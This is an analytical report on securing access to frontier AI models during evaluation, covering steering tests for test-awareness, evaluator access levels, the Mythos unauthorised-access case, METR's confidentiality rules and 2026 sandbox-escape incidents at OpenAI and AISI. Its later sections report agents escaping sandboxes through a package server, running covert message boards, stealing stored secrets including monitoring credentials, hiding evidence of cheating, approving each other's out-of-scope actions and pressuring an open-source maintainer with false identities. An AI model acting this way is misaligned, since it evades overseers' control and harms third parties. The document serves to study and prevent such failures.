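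**Altering activations to test for different behaviour.** To find out whether a suspicion of being tested changes what the model does, the evaluator has to alter that suspicion while keeping the task the same. She writes pairs of prompts that are alike except that one suggests a test and the other suggests real use. She records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts the average for the test prompts from the average for the real-use prompts. This gives a steering vector, *v*. Then she reruns her safety test and adds the vector to the model's activations at that layer:

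*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. Suppose a model refuses to help with an attack in 95% of normal runs but only 70% of steered runs. The evaluator should also try random vectors of the same size, since any large disturbance might make refusals less reliable. If the model still refuses 95% of the time with the random vectors, its good behaviour probably depends partly on recognising the test. In 2025, Tian Tian Hua and colleagues used steering to make a model that recognised tests act as if it were in real use.

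Steering can also create false evidence. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, and the models often reported faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% with chat. Any fault that a steered model reports therefore needs checking against the model's behaviour without steering.

A remote service can calculate the vector, apply it and return only the model's answers. It would have to let the evaluator choose the prompts, layer and strength, and run the random vectors as well.

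Casper and colleagues' claim that evaluators can get deep access without the weights therefore seems sound for all three methods. A copy of the weights would still give evaluators more freedom to invent methods that the developer did not plan for. After the sandbagging game, for example, AISI's researchers added random noise to the weights to see whether it disrupted the sandbagging. The results were unreliable, but the researchers could not have learned this through a service that offered only fine-tuning, probes and steering. None of these experiments gave one team a copy and another team the same tools through a remote service, so nobody has measured what the copy itself adds.

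## Giving outside evaluators access without a copy of the weights

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, so they could test and secure their own systems. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few outsiders had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

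Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The users met in a private online forum devoted to unreleased AI models. They gained access to Mythos by combining one member's access as a contractor with information from another company's data breach. A longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* adds that this member already had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work evaluating those models. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks and tried things like building simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg as saying the group still had access.

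Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. Its statement does not confirm that the group gained access or that an evaluator was involved. The live demonstration makes it likely that the group did access Mythos Preview, but the claim about other unreleased models seems to rest mainly on the source's word.

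Contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers that spring, which may have been part of the same episode. The dates fit, but Bloomberg's source described someone who evaluated models, and the accounts don't match closely enough to be sure.

### Limits by model, person and time

Nobody reported that the group took any weights, so it had only black-box access. That was enough to defeat the purpose of a restricted release, because the group could have used the model for hacking whenever it chose.

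If Bloomberg's report is right, someone with permission to use certain Anthropic models helped others reach one they weren't supposed to have access to. A developer can prevent this by limiting each permission to a named model, so an account for one model doesn't work on another. This causes some delay, since evaluators often compare several snapshots of a model and would need permission for each. A permission that covers every snapshot of one model for the length of one project removes most of that delay.

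Permissions should also be tied to individual people. Hardware security keys and approved devices make it much harder for an evaluator to share her login with friends. She could still type in their requests herself, but only at one person's speed, and the logs would record them under her name.

The number of people with access matters here as much as it does for weights. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had legitimate access through the chosen companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. By the formula used earlier, if each of 3,000 people had a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. Having a second person approve every prompt would be unworkable in a testing programme, so with this many users the developer has to limit what each account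 can do.

Expiry dates on accounts reduce the risk further. Suppose 40 contractors each need an account for two weeks a year. Closing each account after two weeks, instead of leaving it open all year, reduces the number of account-days on which a stolen login would work from 14,600 to 560.

These limits work even when nobody notices anything odd. A monitor for dangerous requests will find very little if a group is building simple websites, but an expired account rejects every request.

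### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have had no shared way to describe how much access a test involves. In January 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed one in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They consider access to the model, information about the model and time separately, then combine them into three access levels (ALs). Each level includes everything in the one below.

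| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs and outputs, reasoning traces, snapshots, helpful-only versions, the option of turning classifiers off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to classifiers |
| Information | Outline of the training data, system prompt, safeguards and how well they perform, assertions about the developer's own tests | Details of how the developer ran its tests, settings for tools | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
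| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the results |

AL1, called black-box access, already gives an evaluator much more than an ordinary customer gets, including a model without safety training. AL2 adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses. An evaluator who asks 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the right answer, but with log-probabilities she can read off the 1% after asking once. The gradients at AL3 show how a small change to any of the model's internal numbers would change its output, which helps an evaluator search systematically for inputs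 or alterations that bring out hidden behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the standards of access in the EU Code of Practice, and think developers could offer AL2 now. Some tests have fallen short even of AL1. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers may also share little information. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR could not learn from it how OpenAI got those results.

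More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. An evaluator with only a few days gets more from log-probabilities, which reduce the number of runs she needs, than from a thousand pages of internal reports she has no time to read. But Charnock and colleagues argue that no amount of information fully replaces access to the model. For example, a hidden trigger may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the whole training dataset. The auditing experiments only partly support this, since AI investigators sometimes found more with well-designed black-box tools.

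Even AL3 can leave the weights on the developer's own servers.

### Is changing a model riskier than reading it?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, approached the same problem from a security perspective. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents an Access–Risk Matrix that rates eight kinds of access against seven security risks, plus "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm. Google supported the project, and 39 experts, including some from AI companies, contributed through workshops and consultations.

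The ratings measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A high rating doesn't mean the attack is likely. Here is how the matrix rates three of the eight kinds of access.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
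|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | Not rated | High |

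Hurel and colleagues conclude that the power to change a model's internals carries the highest risk. Charnock and colleagues instead see the greatest danger in full access to activations and gradients, because someone who reads enough of them may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even weights. They place ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model, at AL2 and consider it unlikely to pose significant security risks at that level.

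The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the risk of changing a model depends on which copy the evaluator changes. RUSI worries mainly that tampering lasts and affects every later user. That can happen if an evaluator can alter the version the public uses, but not if she fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards. She could still misuse that copy while it exists, since fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but an evaluator who already works with a helpful-only version would gain little from removing them.

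The high rating for theft under "reading" also covers two very different permissions, because RUSI counts both activations and weights as internals that an evaluator might read. Anyone who can read all the weights can copy the model, while someone who sees activations for a few thousand words is far from being able to copy it. A developer using the matrix should therefore rate the two separately.

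RUSI borrowed the labels AL1 to AL3 but changed what some of them cover. It puts raw reasoning traces at AL2, although Charnock and colleagues include them at AL1, and its AL3 includes full access to the weights. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "AL3" without further detail could later disagree about whether the evaluator may have the weights. A contract that lists the permitted operations avoids this.

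The matrix rates querying as high risk for bypassing safeguards. That will look strange to someone evaluating a reduced-safeguard model, since the developer has already removed many of the safeguards. The rating is more useful as a warning about records, because evaluators write down prompts that defeat the safeguards, and anyone who obtains their notes can try those prompts on the public product. RUSI also rates evaluation data and results as high risk for accidental exposure, so the reports need protection even when the model is well guarded.

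The matrix also leaves out harm that a model does on its own initiative, because it covers only people who exploit access or make mistakes. It rates control of the test environment as high for access that outlasts its purpose and medium for bypassing safeguards, but it has no rating for a model that tries to leave the sandbox.

RUSI's recommended safeguards make the developer responsible for every technical control, such as automatic expiry of logins. Most procedures and all contract terms are joint responsibilities, including a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins, a checklist for ending access, and a search for dormant accounts. These ordinary measures address the weaknesses in the Mythos case better than any further protection of the weights would have.

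### A remote interface to the model's internals

The simplest way for a developer to keep the weights on its own systems is to give evaluators a remote interface through which they can fine-tune, probe or steer the model. The developer can log each request, cap the amount of data that leaves its systems and cut off an evaluator who misbehaves.

The developer still has to trust an outside evaluator not to misuse the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. The outputs may also reveal details of the model's architecture. Researchers have worked out the width of a closed model's layers, for example, from log-probabilities alone. An interface that returns activations and gradients needs tighter caps than one that returns only text.

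The evaluator takes a risk too. She can't see whether the model that answers is the one the developer plans to release, or whether a filter has altered the output. Staff at the developer could also copy her test questions and train the next model to fail or refuse those in particular, which would make it look safer than it was. Repeating some tests on the public model after release is only a partial check, because the public model has safeguards that the tested version lacked.

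Developers have tried parts of this. OpenAI has let outside users fine-tune models on their own data and see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government testing institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with classifier scores, known weaknesses and design details, to help the institutes look for ways around the classifiers. But Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access to a closed model. The evidence that white-box methods find more came mainly from models whose weights anyone can download.

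### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. This protects both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions.

In outline, the developer and the evaluator would set up an enclave test by agreeing on a test program and both inspecting it. When the enclave loads the program, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of it, and each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator her encrypted questions, only after both checks succeed. The program runs the questions through the model, scores the answers and releases only the result that both sides agreed to release. A pass or fail for each of 500 questions takes 63 bytes, far too little to hold a copy of the weights.

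Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys authenticate the fingerprint. They also have to trust whoever checked the program, because a bug in it could leak weights or questions. Some attacks bypass the encryption by measuring, for example, how long a computation takes, which is partly why RUSI rates the theft risk from access to computing infrastructure as medium.

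RUSI lists enclaves among the controls that developers should provide, but the arrangement protects the questions only if the evaluator can check the fingerprint herself. If the developer alone builds, runs and vouches for the enclave, it may keep the weights from the evaluator, but she has to take the developer's word that nobody can read her test.

Enclaves best suit fixed tests, such as a set of secret questions about pathogens with known answers. Exploratory work is harder because an evaluator who gets a surprising answer wants to change the next question, and changing the program requires another inspection. The two sides can approve a more flexible program that sends full transcripts to the evaluator alone, but then the developer can't see what the evaluator is asking a reduced-safeguard model to do and so can't notice misuse. The developer would have to rely on choosing a trustworthy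 evaluator and limiting the number of questions.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought such tools would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone could use them reliably at scale. Enclaves still required all the parties to be online at the same time. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. This would help an evaluator who suspects that she tested a different model from the one she was promised, but these proofs are also hard to use at scale.

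### A guarded room

The developer can also invite evaluators to work on its machines in a supervised room on its premises. RAND proposed a room like this for a developer's own researchers. For outsiders, Charnock and colleagues point to practices that are routine in other industries, including on-site rooms for reading documents, escorts, background checks and a ban on connecting visitors' devices to the wireless network.

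A secure room could support every method that needs the weights, including unplanned ones such as the AI Security Institute's trial of random noise. Searching evaluators at the door would not stop them from leaving with what they had learned inside. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

The developer has to trust its guards and the isolation of its network, and the evaluator has to trust machines that belong to the company she is examining. She also gives up most of the privacy of her tests. She will usually need her own software, and every program she brings in has to pass a security review because it could secretly copy data out. If a team of three works for 20 working days, the room is occupied for a month. An escort who stays throughout adds 20 days of staff time, and the evaluators can't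 do other work at their own offices during that time.

Inspectors in other fields accept these drawbacks, but there had been no white-box pilot by January 2026, so outside evaluators had not shown that a room works for closed frontier models either. Most dangerous-capability tests don't need a room, and a remote interface is cheaper and lets evaluators change direction quickly. The enclave is worth the trouble when the questions must stay secret from the developer, and the room is worth it when an evaluator has a specific reason to handle the weights in a way that no interface supports.

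### METR's rules for confidential access

The evaluator's own organisation has to control who uses the model, wherever it runs. METR, which often tests models before their release, has published an outline of its rules, accurate as of 17 February 2026. The rules are mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, but METR notes they also limit how much any one insider knows.

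METR assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from "public" to "internally siloed" (the only two named in its outline). The levels cover the organisation's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as the models. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so nobody has to remember how secret something is. More of METR's staff can see its own methods and test tasks, and it eventually publishes much of that work.

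METR restricts access to unreleased models most tightly. Only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can send it prompts or see its answers. METR also makes a separate, secret copy of its testing software for each evaluation, open only to the people working on it. Each model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. They refer to the developer as "playful-panda lab".

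The codenames probably help because people who don't know that a model exists are less likely to go looking for it. After Anthropic publicized Mythos Preview, Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that the publicity was in effect a challenge to break in.

New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR's rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title displayed on the screen outside a conference room, or a bet on a public forecasting site about something staff know from work. Saying that METR does not have access to a model can also be a leak, because refusing to answer the next time would then imply that it does. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

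METR's technical controls fit the limits that the Mythos case calls for. Staff log in with phishing-resistant methods and can reach most services only from approved devices. A central system checks that each request to a model is authorised, and researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to see. METR limits how long access lasts mostly by removing it when someone's work changes, and uses periodic reviews to catch any access it missed. Its outline doesn't mention accounts that expire automatically, so access that should have been removed could last until the next review.

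Confidentiality makes research harder. If two teams at METR test models from different companies, neither can read the other's transcripts, so if both models cheat in the same way, each team may think the behaviour is peculiar to its own model. Someone with permission to see both sets of transcripts has to compare them, or the teams have to describe the behaviour to each other without identifying the models. The rules also restrict public comment. Staff may discuss specific points that public information supports, but outside official statements METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that a certain company has nothing close to some ability. This protects what developers have told METR in confidence, but an evaluator who knows that a public claim is misleading may be unable to say so.

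A developer can check only some of this from outside. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor examined the design of its controls as of one date. A longer audit, known as Type II, tests whether the controls keep working over a period of months. If all of METR's requests come through its central system, the developer may be unable to tell which researcher sent them and would need METR's logs to investigate a leak. If each researcher had a separate login that worked for only one model and expired when the evaluation ended, the developer could trace the leak itself and shut off one account without stopping everyone else's tests.

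## OpenAI's July 2026 test environment failure

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, and at least once they considered stopping the test but let it run.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. Many copies of each model ran as agents, each using tools to work on a task over many steps. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had left out the classifiers that block hacking in its public products. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, and agents could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines to fetch and store software packages.

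Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model, but limiting who was authorised to use it didn't prevent the failure. The agents' own access mattered more, and so did who could stop them.

### What staff decided between May and July

Months before the escape, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time. The employees said OpenAI added no extra security afterward. This account comes from a New York Times report carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, includes OpenAI's reply that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

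Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, where agents in separate runs left each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, does not say whom the team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the staff "determined" this. OpenAI itself uses the word "advised", which does not establish who made the decision, or whether anyone did.

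A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and put it out of action. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and set up a new copy. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, or that agents in separate tests had been working together. One team had seen the board in May, and other responders had identified it eight days earlier.

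Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July with the repairs in place. Shortly after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again. By 11 July, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, two weeks after the on-call staff had advised against stopping the run.

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity around Artifactory led OpenAI to investigate, and by 20 July it had linked the breach to its own agents.

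OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says they "should have". OpenAI admits a mistake with the second wording, but neither document explains the reasoning of the people involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for this omission. An outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, doesn't supply the explanation either, because it covers how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July and leaves out the events of May.

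### A shared credential and a service with internet access

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI supplied it so that agents could download packages, but it also let them store files that agents in other runs could read, so they could start the message board without exploiting any flaw. A download-only credential would have followed least privilege more closely and made the board harder to start.

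A shared credential also makes an investigation harder. If a hundred runs log in as the same user, the log records all their actions under that user, and cancelling the credential to stop one run interrupts the other ninety-nine. The CIA's tool developers had a similar problem with their shared passwords. Giving each run its own credential takes little staff time, because a program can issue the credentials and cancel them when the runs end.

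OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Two days later the agents had a new message board. The rebuilt Artifactory let them create folders without logging in, and they wrote messages in the folder names. Anyone who removes a credential also needs to check what the service still allows without a login.

The second access failure was that Artifactory could reach the internet even though the sandbox couldn't. Artifactory needed the connection to fetch packages, but agents found ways to make it fetch other things for them. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect to the internet from outside its sandbox, and the agent then went through Artifactory.

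A list of the sandbox's own permissions would correctly have shown no internet access. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of O'Hara, who might be able to change his own permissions, shows why such a list is not enough. A reviewer also has to check which services an agent can reach, what those services can reach, and whether the agent can make them act on its behalf.

Some programs' service accounts also had more permissions than they needed, according to an excerpt from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference that the programmer Simon Willison published. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of the research environment read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which should have been inaccessible to anything the tool was monitoring.

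Agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide that they had cheated. In the cases OpenAI found, they never changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw, so the separation between the agents and those logs did hold.

### Who could stop the test

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. The timing made this worse, because 27 June was a Saturday and the alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays, when the people who understood the tests were less likely to be at work. If only a senior manager can stop a test, the on-call engineer has to reach one before the test can be stopped.

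The engineer also has reasons to wait. Stopping a run causes a delay that she will have to explain on Monday, while the harm from letting it continue may never happen. Nothing published shows whether the on-call staff in June knew how executives had answered the earlier warnings, but an engineer who did know could reasonably expect little thanks for a delay.

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, were responsible for many daily security decisions. This arrangement raises a separation-of-duties concern because a president also has to get products out on time, so the same person can be under pressure to meet a launch date and decide how much security a test needs. This doesn't mean Brockman made a bad decision about this test, and no published account shows that he made any decision about it.

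Some staff may have been able to stop agents whenever they chose. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found OpenAI agents also exchanging messages on a German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI appeared on the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If this inference is correct, the lack of a rule about when to stop an agent was a bigger problem at OpenAI than a lack of people able to stop one.

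### How an evaluator's permissions become the model's

A computer usually checks which account issued a command and what that account may do, but not whether a person or an AI agent was using it. If an evaluator starts an agent under her own account, the agent may be able to open her files and use any login details stored there. If she also has permission to copy model weights for another project, the agent gets that permission without anyone having decided to grant it, unless something else blocks it.

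An agent may use a trustworthy evaluator's access in ways she never would, and vetting her does not prevent this. NIST's least-privilege control covers programs that act for users. For model testing, this means each run's credential should carry only the permissions its task needs, and none of the evaluator's own.

In OpenAI's case, the agents mostly used credentials that were supplied to their workloads, stolen from servers, or exposed online by strangers. There is no published report that they used an evaluator's personal login. The same principle applies, because agents could use any credential they could reach, whoever it was for.

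On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the others. A permission that looks harmless for one run can be dangerous when a thousand runs can share what they do with it. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. If the runs are isolated from each other, one gets out on average. If the first one out can tell the rest, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 can get out.

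Some of the agents' access remained after the runs in which they had gained it. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to create a new administrator credential. Schulte had similarly kept a session open on the CIA's server.

The agents imitated two-person control. One noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and waited for permission. Another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Neither agent had authority to approve the action. Other agents refused to take part, so a second agent can sometimes act as a check. But identically trained copies of a model are poor independent approvers, and a rule requiring two approvals has to specify whose approval counts.

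### What the remedies limit

OpenAI's plan covers the models' training as well as security. Six of its measures concern access or the authority to act.

| Remedy | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Workloads can reach only approved destinations and cannot change the limits | Least privilege, with some separation of duties |
| Independent layers | The sandbox and the wider cluster each have their own network controls | Neither, though similar to a lock with two keys |
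| Halting tools | Staff can stop every run of a certain test, agent or workload type | Neither |
| 30-minute rule | Staff pause an activity if they can't show that a severe alert is false | Neither |
| Tighter access to weights | OpenAI moves the research model's weights to restricted storage | Least privilege |
| Defined decision rights | A protocol sets out who may pause, isolate or restart | Separation of duties, if the person running a test can't approve its restart |

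The network limits address the central access failure most directly. Limiting where a workload can connect is ordinary least privilege, and preventing the workload from changing that limit separates using a permission from granting it. OpenAI applies both controls to supporting services, so an agent that takes over a service like Artifactory should not be able to open new connections from it.

If two layers each fail to stop 1% of escape attempts, and they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through both. But if agents can use a shared service to bypass both layers, the second layer adds no protection against that route. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from this research environment and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk workloads can reach.

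The halting tools and the 30-minute rule shorten the time an agent has to do harm, but they don't remove any of its permissions in advance. In July, Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that an organisation should know whether it can spot an AI in its network and shut it down fast. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. If the new rule had applied and someone had paged the responders within half an hour of the alert, they would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, before the agents started reading the stored secrets at 14:43.

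The new rule also says a run should stop unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if the alert counted as severe. OpenAI is also working on tools that end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The rule's weakness is that tired staff may call an alert false too easily, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with correct warnings.

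This depends on a monitor raising the alarm. OpenAI already had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. It now requires them for training and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this incident unfolded, and a different kind of escape might be harder to catch.

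Restricting access to the weights limits who can run the model again, but it would not have kept the agents in their sandbox, because they could misbehave without copying the model. OpenAI said it had locked down the research model's family by 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. An up-to-date register of where every version is stored, which the EU Code of Practice requires for unreleased weights, would make such a lockdown faster and more complete.

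Defining who can make which decisions may be the most useful remedy, but OpenAI has said less about this than about its network controls. It plans to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, order containment and approve a restart, but has not published who will hold each power. NIST's warning about dual authorisation in emergencies applies to stopping a run, not to restarting one. A restart should need approval from two people, including one who is not waiting for the results. Before the restart on 7 July, that person could have asked who else had reported problems with Artifactory.

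Such a check depends on staff reporting what they see. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI introduced a new process in September for raising safety issues internally. A reporting channel would have helped the May team only if the report had reached the people responding in July.

In August, OpenAI said that these measures had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also found that its usual ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, but a test that uses them may not show the model's full ability. Monitoring is easier to keep in such a test because it can detect attacks outside the assigned task without blocking the hacking that the task requires.

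### Would a separate sandbox owner have prevented it?

If separate teams had designed the test and owned the sandbox, the sandbox team might have noticed that Artifactory could reach the internet. That connection was deliberate, so the team could have questioned its safety without first discovering an unknown flaw. A sandbox team with no interest in the scores would also have had less reason to keep the run going in June.

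The sandbox belonged to a larger research environment that many training and evaluation workloads used, so the test's designers probably had not built it just for themselves. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining several flaws that JFrog and OpenAI did not know about. A separate owner could have cut the internet connection without knowing about those flaws, but would have had to decide that the tests could run without it or find another way to supply packages.

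The sandbox owner would also have needed to know about the test's tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An evaluator who looked through past results could have predicted that the agents would spend a long time on tasks they couldn't finish. A sandbox owner who only knew that the test involved hacking would have had less reason to expect the agents to look for a way out of the sandbox.

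Separating the two jobs also adds another point where information can get lost. OpenAI's staff already had parts of the relevant information in different places, but the leaders who needed it on 5 July did not have it. Test environments run by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, also failed in 2026. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

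Separate ownership would therefore have given OpenAI another chance to catch the problem, but would not by itself have made the escape unlikely. It would have been more useful if the sandbox owner could also stop a test without anyone else's approval and had to see every report about the sandbox, whichever team wrote it. Such an owner would have known in late May that agents were reaching the internet, six weeks before they reached Hugging Face's servers.

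## Outside testers who ran their own test environments

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines. Within eight days of OpenAI tracing that attack, two more failures came to light in environments that outside testers had built. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its tests internet access, while Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, had meant to keep its tests offline but left a connection open. In both cases, models acted against real people or organisations.

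### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. In July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems, with open internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would.

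According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that alert people, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

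No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI. The sandbox protected AISI from the agents but did not protect anyone else. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without network limits, and was not surprised that the agents then attacked real targets.

AISI designed the ranges and chose the settings. *Incident Report* doesn't name the person or team that approved internet access, only saying that AISI had accepted the risk for earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests most likely to produce attacks had the loosest network controls. AISI also had a recent reason to reconsider, because on 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the approval had expired with each new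 generation of models, someone would have had to decide again whether to accept the risk.

AISI's security team, which was not running the test, detected the problem. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI had taken more than five hours to begin stopping runs after its alert on 19 July.

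But that hour is counted from the alert, and the agents had been acting out of scope since 25 July. General security monitoring raised the alert after detecting an unusual kind of traffic. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have continued for longer.

A short trial might have caught the problem earlier. The figures imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope. If runs were independent, ten closely watched trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one out-of-scope run. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and account details that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left exposed by another company's agent. Open internet access therefore also spoiled the measurement, because some runs started with help from other agents.

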